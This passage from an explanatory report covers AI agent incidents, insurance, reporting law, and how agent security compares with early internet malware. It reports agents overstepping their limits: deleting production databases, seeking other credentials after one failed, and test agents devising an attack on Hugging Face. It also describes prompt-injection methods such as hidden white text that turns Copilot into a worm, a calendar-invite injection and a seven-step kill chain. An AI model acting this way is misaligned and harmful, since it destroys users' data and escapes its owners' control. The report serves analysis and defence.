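Railway also offered narrower tokens than the one Jer Crane had created, including tokens limited to a single project or its test environment. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design made the broadest token the easiest to create, and promises to review it. The deletion delay also caused a minor problem for a customer named meirelon, who saw deleted volumes still listed, took this for a fault and kept repeating the command (*Detached volumes can't be deleted*).

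### Amazon's disputed approval rules

In December 2025 an outage hit Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending, in one of the cloud service's 39 regions. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent fix a problem without human intervention. Amazon blamed misconfigured access and said the same mistake could happen with any tool, but it still introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule applies to an agent's access.

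A second dispute followed in March 2026, after Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, including one that kept customers from checking out for about six hours. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that an internal document prepared for a meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The Decoder reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted code changes.

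Amazon calls reports of new approval requirements false. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer wrong advice based on an outdated internal wiki. The company has since updated its guidance. Roytburg also cites an internal note in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon could have added such friction without a rule aimed at AI, so the two accounts may differ less than they seem to. The only new approval rule it has confirmed is the peer review, which does not apply specifically to AI.

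### Controls for agents and what they cost

Abdelwahab recommends tokens whose permissions match the task. The restaurant-equipment wholesaler could give its assistant one credential that reads orders and another that saves draft replies, and neither could delete anything. The service that receives the credential enforces these limits, so they hold even when the model makes a mistake. Tokens that expire quickly also give a thief less time to use them. But someone has to work out what each task requires, and the agent stops whenever that person has left out a permission it needs. People create broad tokens to avoid this work.

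An agent that can edit files on its own machine may also be able to edit the permission rules stored there. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) therefore moves the permission check to a separate server, for which the agent has no credentials. Each message from a user carries a signature made with that person's secret key. To use a tool, the agent must refer to the latest signed message, and the server checks whether the person who signed it may take this action with these files or recipients. An email that appears to come from the boss has no valid signature, so it cannot authorize an action. The server can also keep the passwords for other services and supply them only after approving an action.

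The check took at most 0.03 milliseconds. In simulated banking tasks it blocked all seven actions that attackers had induced, as well as one legitimate first-time payment. Kodathala, the only author, both designed and tested the system, so his results mainly show that the rules work in situations he had foreseen. He also found that two agent programs bypassed the server when their built-in tools were left on. The server lets an authorized owner do anything the rules allow, so it would have let Alexey Grigorev's agent destroy his course platform unless he had banned the command beforehand.

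Many agents ask the user to confirm an action before they take it. Other software has used such requests for years, and they work poorly when they are frequent. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) examined the permission lists that phones then displayed before installing an app. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the list during installation, and 3% of online survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about its meaning.

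Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed about 25 million browser warnings. Google Chrome users clicked past 70% of warnings about a site's encryption certificate, which are often false alarms. They heeded most warnings about malware and phishing, clicking past fewer than a quarter.

Anthropic wrote in 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. Users may still be reading the requests, since most are probably harmless, but they rarely refuse one. Employees will probably read requests more carefully if their company requires confirmation only for actions it can't undo. Even then, they have to understand what they are approving, as Grigorev's destroy command showed.

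A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't delete it, as Grigorev and Crane discovered. A company can keep copies in a separate account whose credentials are nowhere on the agent's machine. Some storage services also offer a time lock that stops anyone, including the owner, from deleting a copy before a set date. The company pays for the extra storage and has to practise restoring from it. A locked copy also keeps personal data that a customer has asked the company to erase. Even with nightly copies, the wholesaler could lose a day's orders.

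A spending cap makes an AI provider reject requests once a key has spent a set amount. The victim whose keys supplied the reseller Jet Night paid almost $2 per request, so a $500 cap would have stopped the thieves after about 250 requests instead of more than 500,000. The cap would also stop the wholesaler's own assistant, perhaps on its busiest day, until someone raised the limit. Some cloud budgets only send a warning when spending passes the limit, so a company has to check which kind it has. A cap also fails if the stolen credential lets the thief change it.

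### Insurance

General liability insurance covers injuries and damage to others, errors and omissions insurance covers professional mistakes, and cyber insurance covers events such as computer break-ins. In January 2026 ISO, which drafts standard wording for much of the American market, released three exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. They remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. According to Carrier Management (2026), the American insurer W.R. Berkley went further. Its exclusion, for policies covering company directors and professional mistakes, is meant to bar almost any claim connected with AI.

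Nobody has published how many insurers use these exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write ISO's exclusions, told Carrier Management in July that he did not know. The exclusions matter less for a deleted database than headlines suggest, because standard general liability wording already states that electronic data is not tangible property. A company in Crane's position would claim on its cyber policy first.

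Cyber insurers have moved the other way, and their policies now often explicitly cover AI-related failures. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an opinion piece, explains why Crane's case might still not be covered. Cyber policies are usually written on the assumption that someone broke in, but PocketOS's agent used a valid token. The limit for AI claims can also be much lower than the policy's main limit, for example $500,000 in a $5 million policy.

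Insurance coverage would also differ for the two sides of the Hugging Face break-in. The law firm Stewarts, in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), expects a typical cyber policy to cover unauthorized access whether a person or an agent was responsible, so the victim may well be covered. The company that ran the agents would have more trouble getting coverage. Its cyber policy may cover such claims only if it includes "system failure" and the event fits the policy's definition, and its errors and omissions policy generally requires someone to allege a wrongful act by the company.

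Some insurers now sell policies written for AI agents. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that Cowbell will offer one to small and medium-sized American businesses from 1 January 2027. It can cover agents that exceed their authority, runaway usage charges and LLMjacking. Munich Re insures errors by AI models for up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

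Insurers worry most about a single failure that harms many customers at once. Chubb covers some AI incidents but excludes events that could cause widespread simultaneous harm, according to Buchalter (2026). A break-in at a supplier such as Railway or Fireworks might fall under such an exclusion, so it is worth asking about before buying a policy.

No court ruling on a claim like Crane's has become public. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Carrier Management in July that no leading case yet indicated how courts would read the new exclusions. Policyholder Pulse notes that courts have often read broad exclusions narrowly, and that an insurer must generally defend a whole lawsuit if its policy might cover any part of it. Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight* points out that insurers can also dispute AI claims by relying on definitions already in the policy.

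### Contracts with suppliers

A company whose insurance doesn't cover a loss may try to recover it from the supplier. Standard terms for software and cloud services usually limit the supplier's liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and exclude lost profits. If the wholesaler pays $400 a month, it could recover at most $4,800, even if a week without its online shop cost far more. Large customers can often negotiate a higher limit for data breaches.

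The chain of contracts also makes it harder to recover losses. The car rental companies had bought software from PocketOS, which used Railway for hosting and Cursor for programming, and Cursor used Anthropic's model. A rental company left without its bookings on Saturday morning could normally make a contract claim only against PocketOS. A business can't avoid responsibility to its own customers by blaming its software, as Air Canada learned, so the small company in the middle may owe more than it can recover. A supplier that has promised to pay may also run out of money or, like Zeabur, decide to close.

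European law divides responsibility for personal data in a similar way. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the company that decides how to use the data is answerable to the people concerned, even when a supplier lost it. The supplier has to inform that company "without undue delay", but the regulation sets no specific deadline. Customers can write one into the contract, and Uber's three-day wait for news from Fireworks shows why they might want to.

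### Which incidents the law requires companies to report

No general law requires a company to disclose that its AI system failed. The GDPR requires a company to report a breach of personal data to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Both theft and accidental deletion count as breaches. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected.

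All fifty US states have breach laws too, but these usually apply only when an outsider obtains a name together with sensitive details such as a licence or bank account number. A US company can therefore often delete its customers' records without having to report it.

| Incident | Duty to report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's stolen driver data | To drivers and state authorities | Names with licence numbers |
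| DataTalks.Club's deleted coursework | Under the GDPR, only if students were at risk | The data came back within a day |
| PocketOS's deleted bookings | Generally none in the US | No sign that an outsider obtained them |
| AI keys stolen from Railway | Usually none in the US for the keys alone | A company's key is not personal information |
| Samsung's code in ChatGPT | None | A trade secret, not personal data |
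| Air Canada's wrong advice | None | Nobody lost any data |

Other European rules depend on the kind of company or product. The NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law, requires medium-sized and large firms in listed sectors, including cloud hosting, to send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Severe disruption counts as a significant incident, whatever the cause. Selling restaurant equipment is not a listed sector, so NIS2 would not require the wholesaler to report that its assistant had emptied the order database.

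Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices sold in the European Union to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, also within 24 hours. The altered Claude Code extension in Cursor's store appears to qualify as a severe incident, since the act counts the introduction of malicious code. EchoLeak would not have to be reported, because nobody is known to have exploited it.

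The EU's AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner after a death or a major disruption. Serious incidents are those involving grave harm to people, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Since August 2025 the act has separately required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

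California's law on frontier AI has applied since January 2026, but only to developers of the largest models. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These incidents include losing control of a model, if that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so the California law would probably require a report only if the agents' behaviour met the deception test. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Neither law would apply to the wholesaler or to PocketOS.

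All these duties begin only when a company discovers what happened, so a theft that nobody notices goes unreported.

### Who collects the facts

The best-known public collections of AI incidents rely on what others have published. The AI Incident Database, a volunteer-supported catalogue, lists the PocketOS deletion as incident 1469 and bases the entry on three reports (AI Incident Database, *Railway API*). One of the articles it reproduces dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25, 2026", which was a Saturday, but the entry gives the correct date, 24 April. The OECD's list of AI incidents and the registry compiled by Kumar and colleagues also work from public sources, and none of the three can require companies to answer questions.

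Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can order a company to hand over information and can inspect its premises, but only in matters of personal data. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office can demand information about personal data. The National Cyber Security Centre advises companies but does not regulate them.

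California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports confidentially and will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. Lawsuits can force companies to disclose documents, so the cases against Mercor may reveal more than its public notices did.

Many countries have an aircraft accident investigator with legal powers who publishes the cause whether or not anyone broke the law. No country is known to have an equivalent for AI agents. METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI let outsiders examine its records.

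## How far the comparison with early internet malware holds

The lack of an investigator is one of several things that 2026 has in common with 1988, when no organization was responsible for counting the computers that the Morris worm had infected. Security writers have compared the two periods since 2024, some looking at how the attacks work and others at how companies behave. Critics think the comparison prepares companies for the wrong danger.

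### One channel for data and commands

Bruce Schneier, an American security specialist, begins his comparison with the telephone network in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024). In the 1960s, anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone could make free calls, and the phone hacker John Draper noticed that a toy whistle from a cereal box made that tone. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but callers found new tricks because voices and commands to the telephone switch travelled along the same path. In the 1980s a new standard, Signaling System 7, moved the commands to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working.

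Schneier traces buffer overflows, SQL injection and prompt injection to the same mistake, in which a computer treats an outsider's data as instructions. The 1988 Morris worm exploited this mistake when it attacked the finger service with a buffer overflow. Cohen and colleagues make the same connection for Morris II. Their prompt gets a model to produce another prompt instead of ordinary data, and the next model treats that prompt as code. CERT.at (2025), the Austrian computer emergency team, illustrates the confusion between data and instructions with a story about an actor who slipped a marriage vow into a colleague's copy of the script. The colleague spoke it on set, and the question was whether the promise bound him in real life.

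The argument applies to only part of what happened in either period. Two of the Morris worm's four ways in, the finger service and sendmail's debug command, executed a message as commands, but the other two, trusted logins and guessed passwords, did not. The share is smaller in the recent record, where only 2 of the 72 real harms that Wang and colleagues collected were prompt injections.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that attacks on AI systems are still at an early stage. Second Thoughts' *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*, a 2025 essay, points out that personal computers went on sale in the late 1970s but viruses became a serious problem only 10 to 15 years later. That may be right, but criminals have not been slow to exploit AI in general, since they built a trade in stolen model keys within about a year. Few prompt injections are known, and a likelier reason is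 that stolen keys are easier to turn into money.

### Familiar behaviour

Other resemblances concern people and companies. In 1988 administrators let whole groups of computers trust each other's logins, and in 2026 a token that Jer Crane had created to manage web addresses could delete his live database. Sun shipped sendmail with debugging turned on after programmers had reported the danger to Berkeley, and companies have sold assistants that read mail from strangers for years since prompt injection was named. There are no good figures for either period. The figure of 6,000 infected computers in 1988 came from a guess on television, and nobody knows how many agents are running today.

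Most companies also depend on a few products. The Morris worm spread through only two makes of computer, and companies today choose among a handful of leading AI models. Models from competing suppliers often fail in the same ways. Wang and colleagues found that in 18 of the 108 rebuilt incidents, all five models they tested, from four suppliers, repeated the reported harm. A prompt that successfully attacks one model often works on others too.

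The closest parallel is between experiments that got out of their makers' control. Morris included a check to limit the copies on each machine, and OpenAI meant its test agents to work alone. In both cases, other organizations had to deal with an intrusion before they knew where it came from. But Morris wrote every method his worm used to break in, whereas OpenAI's agents worked out their own attack on Hugging Face.

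Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* compares the laboratory worm that Guan and colleagues built in 2026 with the Morris worm of 1988. Forrester, a research firm that advises companies, says the 1988 worm showed the need for security norms, regulations and laws. It also gives reason to doubt that the new worm would cause a similar incident, because it moved slowly, had no mature means of hiding and would probably have been easy to detect in a real network.

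Trust by default, dependence on a few suppliers and weak reporting are common when businesses adopt any technology quickly, and they would describe cloud storage almost as well. So these similarities support the comparison with early malware less than they seem to.

### A weakness that is also the product

Some writers accept the resemblance but think today's flaws are harder to fix. To fix the finger service, a programmer had to make it check the length of each request. A tester could then confirm that it refused any request that was too long, whatever the request contained. Nobody can check a language model this way, because an attacker can word the same instruction in endless ways.

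Schneier calls a model's tendency to change its behaviour in response to text "a feature, not a bug", since users want it to act on what they write. Google similarly classified Cohen and colleagues' findings about Morris II as "intended behavior" on 30 January 2024, although its AI security team later asked to meet them to discuss the impact and possible defences.

Second Thoughts compares today's agents to Windows 95, on which any program could change any file. Closing off that access would have broken thousands of programs, so Microsoft and the antivirus companies blocked one trick at a time. Early viruses made program files longer, and antivirus software began checking for that. The Chernobyl virus then hid its code in unused space inside files. Microsoft did not finish moving its customers to a different line of Windows until the 2000s.

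The essay mainly argues that early internet malware was the easier problem. Secure designs for operating systems already existed in 1995, and Microsoft had to move programs and users onto one. The essay argues that nobody knows a secure design for language models, even in principle. It acknowledges work on safer agents but finds that each method either restricts what agents can do or only makes attacks take more work. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) quotes Schneier as writing that there are "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks".

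Researchers who study the models are not much more optimistic. Cui, who worked on the role-label experiments, thinks organizations should expect that anything an agent does could be unsafe, but calls that "not a great solution", according to Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack*.

The evidence that the problem is permanent is that several years of searching have not produced a fix. That is a short time compared with the telephone network, where it took about two decades to separate commands from voices. Schneier himself expects that a researcher will someday find a way to make the same separation in AI.

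### What happened to macros

Macros also ran whatever commands a document contained, and Microsoft brought them under control by switching them off by default, without learning to recognize malicious ones. That took 27 years, from the Concept virus in 1995 to 2022. In May 2026, a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, asked how long the industry had taken to make that change and how long it would take to accept the risk of prompt injection.

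A small change finally worked. Microsoft replaced the button that turned on macros in files from the internet with one that led to an explanation, as Check Point Research's *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means* (2022) describes. Microsoft withdrew the change for a time in July 2022 because it was unpopular. Kaspersky's *The return of the macro* criticized the withdrawal as a retreat on a problem more than 20 years old.

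Attackers' use of macros fell by two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022, according to research by the security firm Proofpoint in The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* (2022). Microsoft's new default of blocking macros can't explain the whole fall, because the company announced it only in February and planned to start introducing it in April. Some criminals probably changed methods in anticipation. Many switched to other attachments, such as disk images, so malicious email continued despite the new default.

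The new default blocked macros based on where a file came from, regardless of what they did. A supplier of AI assistants could do something similar by withdrawing an assistant's tools whenever it reads outside text, but users would lose more. An employee can read and edit an invoice in Word without macros, but an assistant that can't look up a customer or send a reply is much less useful. Microsoft could also switch off the part of Word that runs macros and leave the rest working. A language model has no separate part that follows instructions, so the supplier can only limit what the model can access.

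In July 2026 a researcher showed how an attack like Concept could work without a macro. Malwarebytes' *Hidden prompt turns Microsoft Copilot into an AI worm* (2026) describes a Word document containing instructions in white text on a white background. When someone asks Copilot to draft something from that document, it treats the hidden text as part of the request and copies the instructions into the new file. Like Concept, the attack would spread through documents that people share. It has no reported victims, but Microsoft's default block on macros doesn't stop it.

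### Stolen tokens and old advice

Andrew Bolster, a research manager at the software company Synopsys, thought in 2024 that attacks like Morris II were "no different in threat" from SQL injection. Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* reports that he proposed dividing one large AI system into several smaller ones with checks between them. David C sees less similarity between prompt injection and SQL injection, because programmers can completely prevent only SQL injection.

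The largest known thefts, such as the one from Drift, used valid credentials. That is a better argument for treating these incidents as ordinary security problems than one that depends on injection. Kumar and colleagues call agent failures "system failures", meaning that a model's behaviour causes harm in combination with credentials, tools and delegated authority.

The main advice is also old. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping production credentials in an account the agent can't use and requiring a person's approval for payments and destructive commands. They justify this with the principle of least privilege, under which each program gets only the access its task requires. Security engineers have taught this principle since the 1970s.

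Even writers who treat prompt injection as a new kind of malware arrive at similar advice. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, divide such attacks into seven steps:

1. getting the instructions into the system
2. overcoming the model's safety training
3. finding out what the system can reach
4. remaining in its stored data
5. receiving new orders from the attacker
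6. spreading to other users or devices
7. doing the damage

They don't expect to stop the first step with current models, so they advise companies to block the later steps, for example by limiting what an agent may do.

The article compares these campaigns with Stuxnet, the 2010 worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and NotPetya, which entered companies in 2017 through an update to Ukrainian tax software. Both are much more complex than any malware from 1988 to 2004, so the early worms may not be the closest comparison in the history of malware.

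The evidence for all seven steps comes from incomplete demonstrations. In one, instructions in the title of a calendar invitation got Google's assistant to open a Zoom call and broadcast video of a user who had only asked about upcoming meetings. Neither that attack nor Morris II included the third or fifth step. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) reports that two of the three AI worms it examined covered five steps, more than any other type of attack.

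Ordinary security weaknesses explain well why one mistake or theft did so much damage, but not as well why PocketOS's agent looked for another credential when the first one failed.

### Malware needs an author

Malware is written by someone, but 62 of the 72 real harms in Wang and colleagues' collection involved no attacker. Much of the response to early malware would be useless in those cases, because there is no author to prosecute and often no software flaw to patch. A company that prepares only for worms and hidden commands may leave its backups where an AI agent can delete them.

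This objection is correct about agents that harm their own company, but it doesn't apply to the break-ins at Drift, Fireworks or Railway, where the thieves knew what they wanted. That count also leaves out these break-ins.

The contrast with Replit's agent is also weaker for the Morris worm than for later malware. Morris entered other people's computers on purpose, but most of the disruption came from his programming errors. The contrast is much sharper for Melissa, which its author released under a false description.

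### Bridges, aircraft and employees

If many failures happen without anyone intending them, industrial accidents may be a better comparison. Kumar and colleagues took part of their method from aviation. NASA runs a system where pilots and others can voluntarily report safety problems. NASA merges multiple reports of the same event and warns that the collection can't show how often such events happen. Kumar and colleagues do the same with their registry. Aviation authorities can still calculate accident rates from other records because they know how many flights take off, but nobody keeps a comparable count for agents.

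Engineers prevent accidents with safety margins, such as building a bridge stronger than its expected load requires. A Hacker News commenter objected to a proposal to treat language models the same way. The commenter argued that a system that fails against one prompt injection in 100 is insecure because an attacker will keep trying, whereas bridge builders mostly don't have to plan for attackers.

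That is correct for injection and theft, but safety margins work much better against ordinary mistakes, where no one is searching for the weak point. If an agent empties a database once in a thousand tasks, a backup stored elsewhere and a 48-hour delay on deletions reduce the loss to a few hours' work, whatever caused the mistake.

The other possible comparison is with a careless employee. Schneier, replying to a reader of his 2024 essay, wrote that human and AI assistants will both make mistakes, and that the interesting question is whether they make "the same kinds of mistakes". Wang and colleagues partly answer this question. They took 208 sessions in which a model had caused harm, returned to the first harmful step, and had the same model choose again five times. They then repeated this with one thing changed, such as an added warning.

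| What changed the model's choice | Sessions out of 208 |
|---|---|
| Removing the task's request for the step, or the pressure to take it | 63 |
| A warning about the hazard, whether early or late | 53 |
| Nothing, although the model had seen the hazard | 42 |
| No change needed, because the harm was a rare slip | 14 |

The same session can fall into both of the first two rows, and some sessions fit none of the four. In these sessions, the model acts like an employee who does what the task seems to ask, or who doesn't know that the test folder leads to live files. The rare slips are surprising because the models mostly repeated their choice, while a tired person who deletes the wrong folder would usually not do it again in the same situation.

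This makes an agent's mistakes easier to find beforehand. A supplier can run Wang and colleagues' rebuilt incidents on a new model for between $0.54 and $47, depending on the model. It also means that the same mistake could happen at many companies, because every customer of the same model may have an assistant that would make it. The comparison with employees explains a single deletion well, but Windows in 2003 is the better comparison for the number of companies exposed to the same fault.

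### The two periods side by side

Each computer that Slammer infected went on to attack others, whereas in 2025 and 2026 most harm stayed inside one company or reached others through keys that a supplier held for them. Shai-Hulud copied itself from company to company, but it needed no language model. The laboratory worm of 2026 spread far more slowly than Slammer, but it chose its own attacks, so patching one flaw would not stop it.

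Institutions are harder to compare, because earlier malware had already led to emergency response teams, breach laws and security agencies before ChatGPT appeared. AI suppliers have also reacted faster than Microsoft did with early malware, at least when they could fix the problem without changing the model.

Some lessons from that time are disputed. The lasting gains against the computer viruses of the early 2000s came mostly from suppliers changing their products' defaults. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, compared prompt injection with those viruses but wrote that everyone needs to understand "responsible usage", as Willison quotes him. Stressing users' habits is convenient for a supplier like OpenAI.

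| Point | 1988 to 2004 | 2022 to 2026 | Views that fit the recent record best |
|---|---|---|---|
| How harm spreads | Programs copied themselves between computers | Mostly through credentials held by suppliers, or not at all; Shai-Hulud copied itself without a model | Ordinary security |
| Who causes it | Someone who wrote the program, though some damage was unintended | Thieves in the supplier break-ins; nobody in 62 of 72 harms from agents' own actions | Ordinary security for the thefts, accidents or employees' mistakes for the agents |
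| Whether a fix exists | Yes for most flaws, and testers could check it; macros took 27 years | Yes for permissions, databases and backups; no complete fix for models that follow outside text | Ordinary security around the model, "harder than before" inside it |
| How long institutions took | Two weeks for CERT, 14 months for a conviction, 16 years for a firewall on by default | Days to months for suppliers' repairs, nearly three years for the EU's first reporting duty for the most powerful models, no accident investigator yet | Early malware for the slow defaults, accidents for the missing investigator |

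The comparison with early internet malware holds best for attacks in which a model follows instructions in a stranger's email, but these attacks have caused the least recorded harm. The comparison accurately describes why the model follows the instructions, but it is a poor guide to who lost data and how.

### Events that would change the assessment

Cohen and colleagues forecast in early 2024 that worms like theirs would attack real products "very soon", perhaps within two or three years, which would be by early 2027. If a prompt copied itself through several companies' assistants and the victims confirmed it, the comparison with 1988 would be much stronger. If this doesn't happen by then, the forecast will have been wrong about the timing, but supporters of the comparison could still say that viruses also started slowly or that victims didn't notice. It would be stronger evidence against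 the comparison if an investigation searched the records of many companies' agents for hidden instructions and found hardly any.

The claim that the present problem is harder than early internet malware would be much weaker if a model could keep instructions and data apart even when skilled attackers were free to invent new wordings. It would also be weaker if a design such as CaMeL could complete nearly every task that an unprotected assistant can. Each new generation of models that attackers can trick with new wordings supports the claim a little more.

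The macro precedent applies only if customers tolerate a stricter default. Suppliers would have to ship assistants that lose access to their tools when they read outside text, and most companies would have to leave that setting alone. If suppliers withdrew the default, as Microsoft did in July 2022, but unlike Microsoft did not restore it, that would suggest the precedent doesn't carry over. The Replit user's suggestion to reconnect the live and development databases is a small sign of how that could happen.

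Insurers are in a good position to test the ordinary-security view because they see claims from both careful and careless companies. If firms with narrow access tokens and separate backups rarely suffer large losses, whichever AI model they use, the view is mostly right.

The comparison with accidents would be weaker if investigators found that text written by an attacker had caused deletions previously recorded as mistakes. If reports of both incidents and near misses kept showing the same few hazards, and losses fell once companies removed them, that would support the comparison.

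If a model update led agents at hundreds of companies to delete the wrong data on the same day, the comparison with careless staff would fail, because employees at different companies don't all change their habits overnight. The event would resemble the Slammer worm more closely than any incident recorded since 2022 has, although nobody would have designed it to spread.
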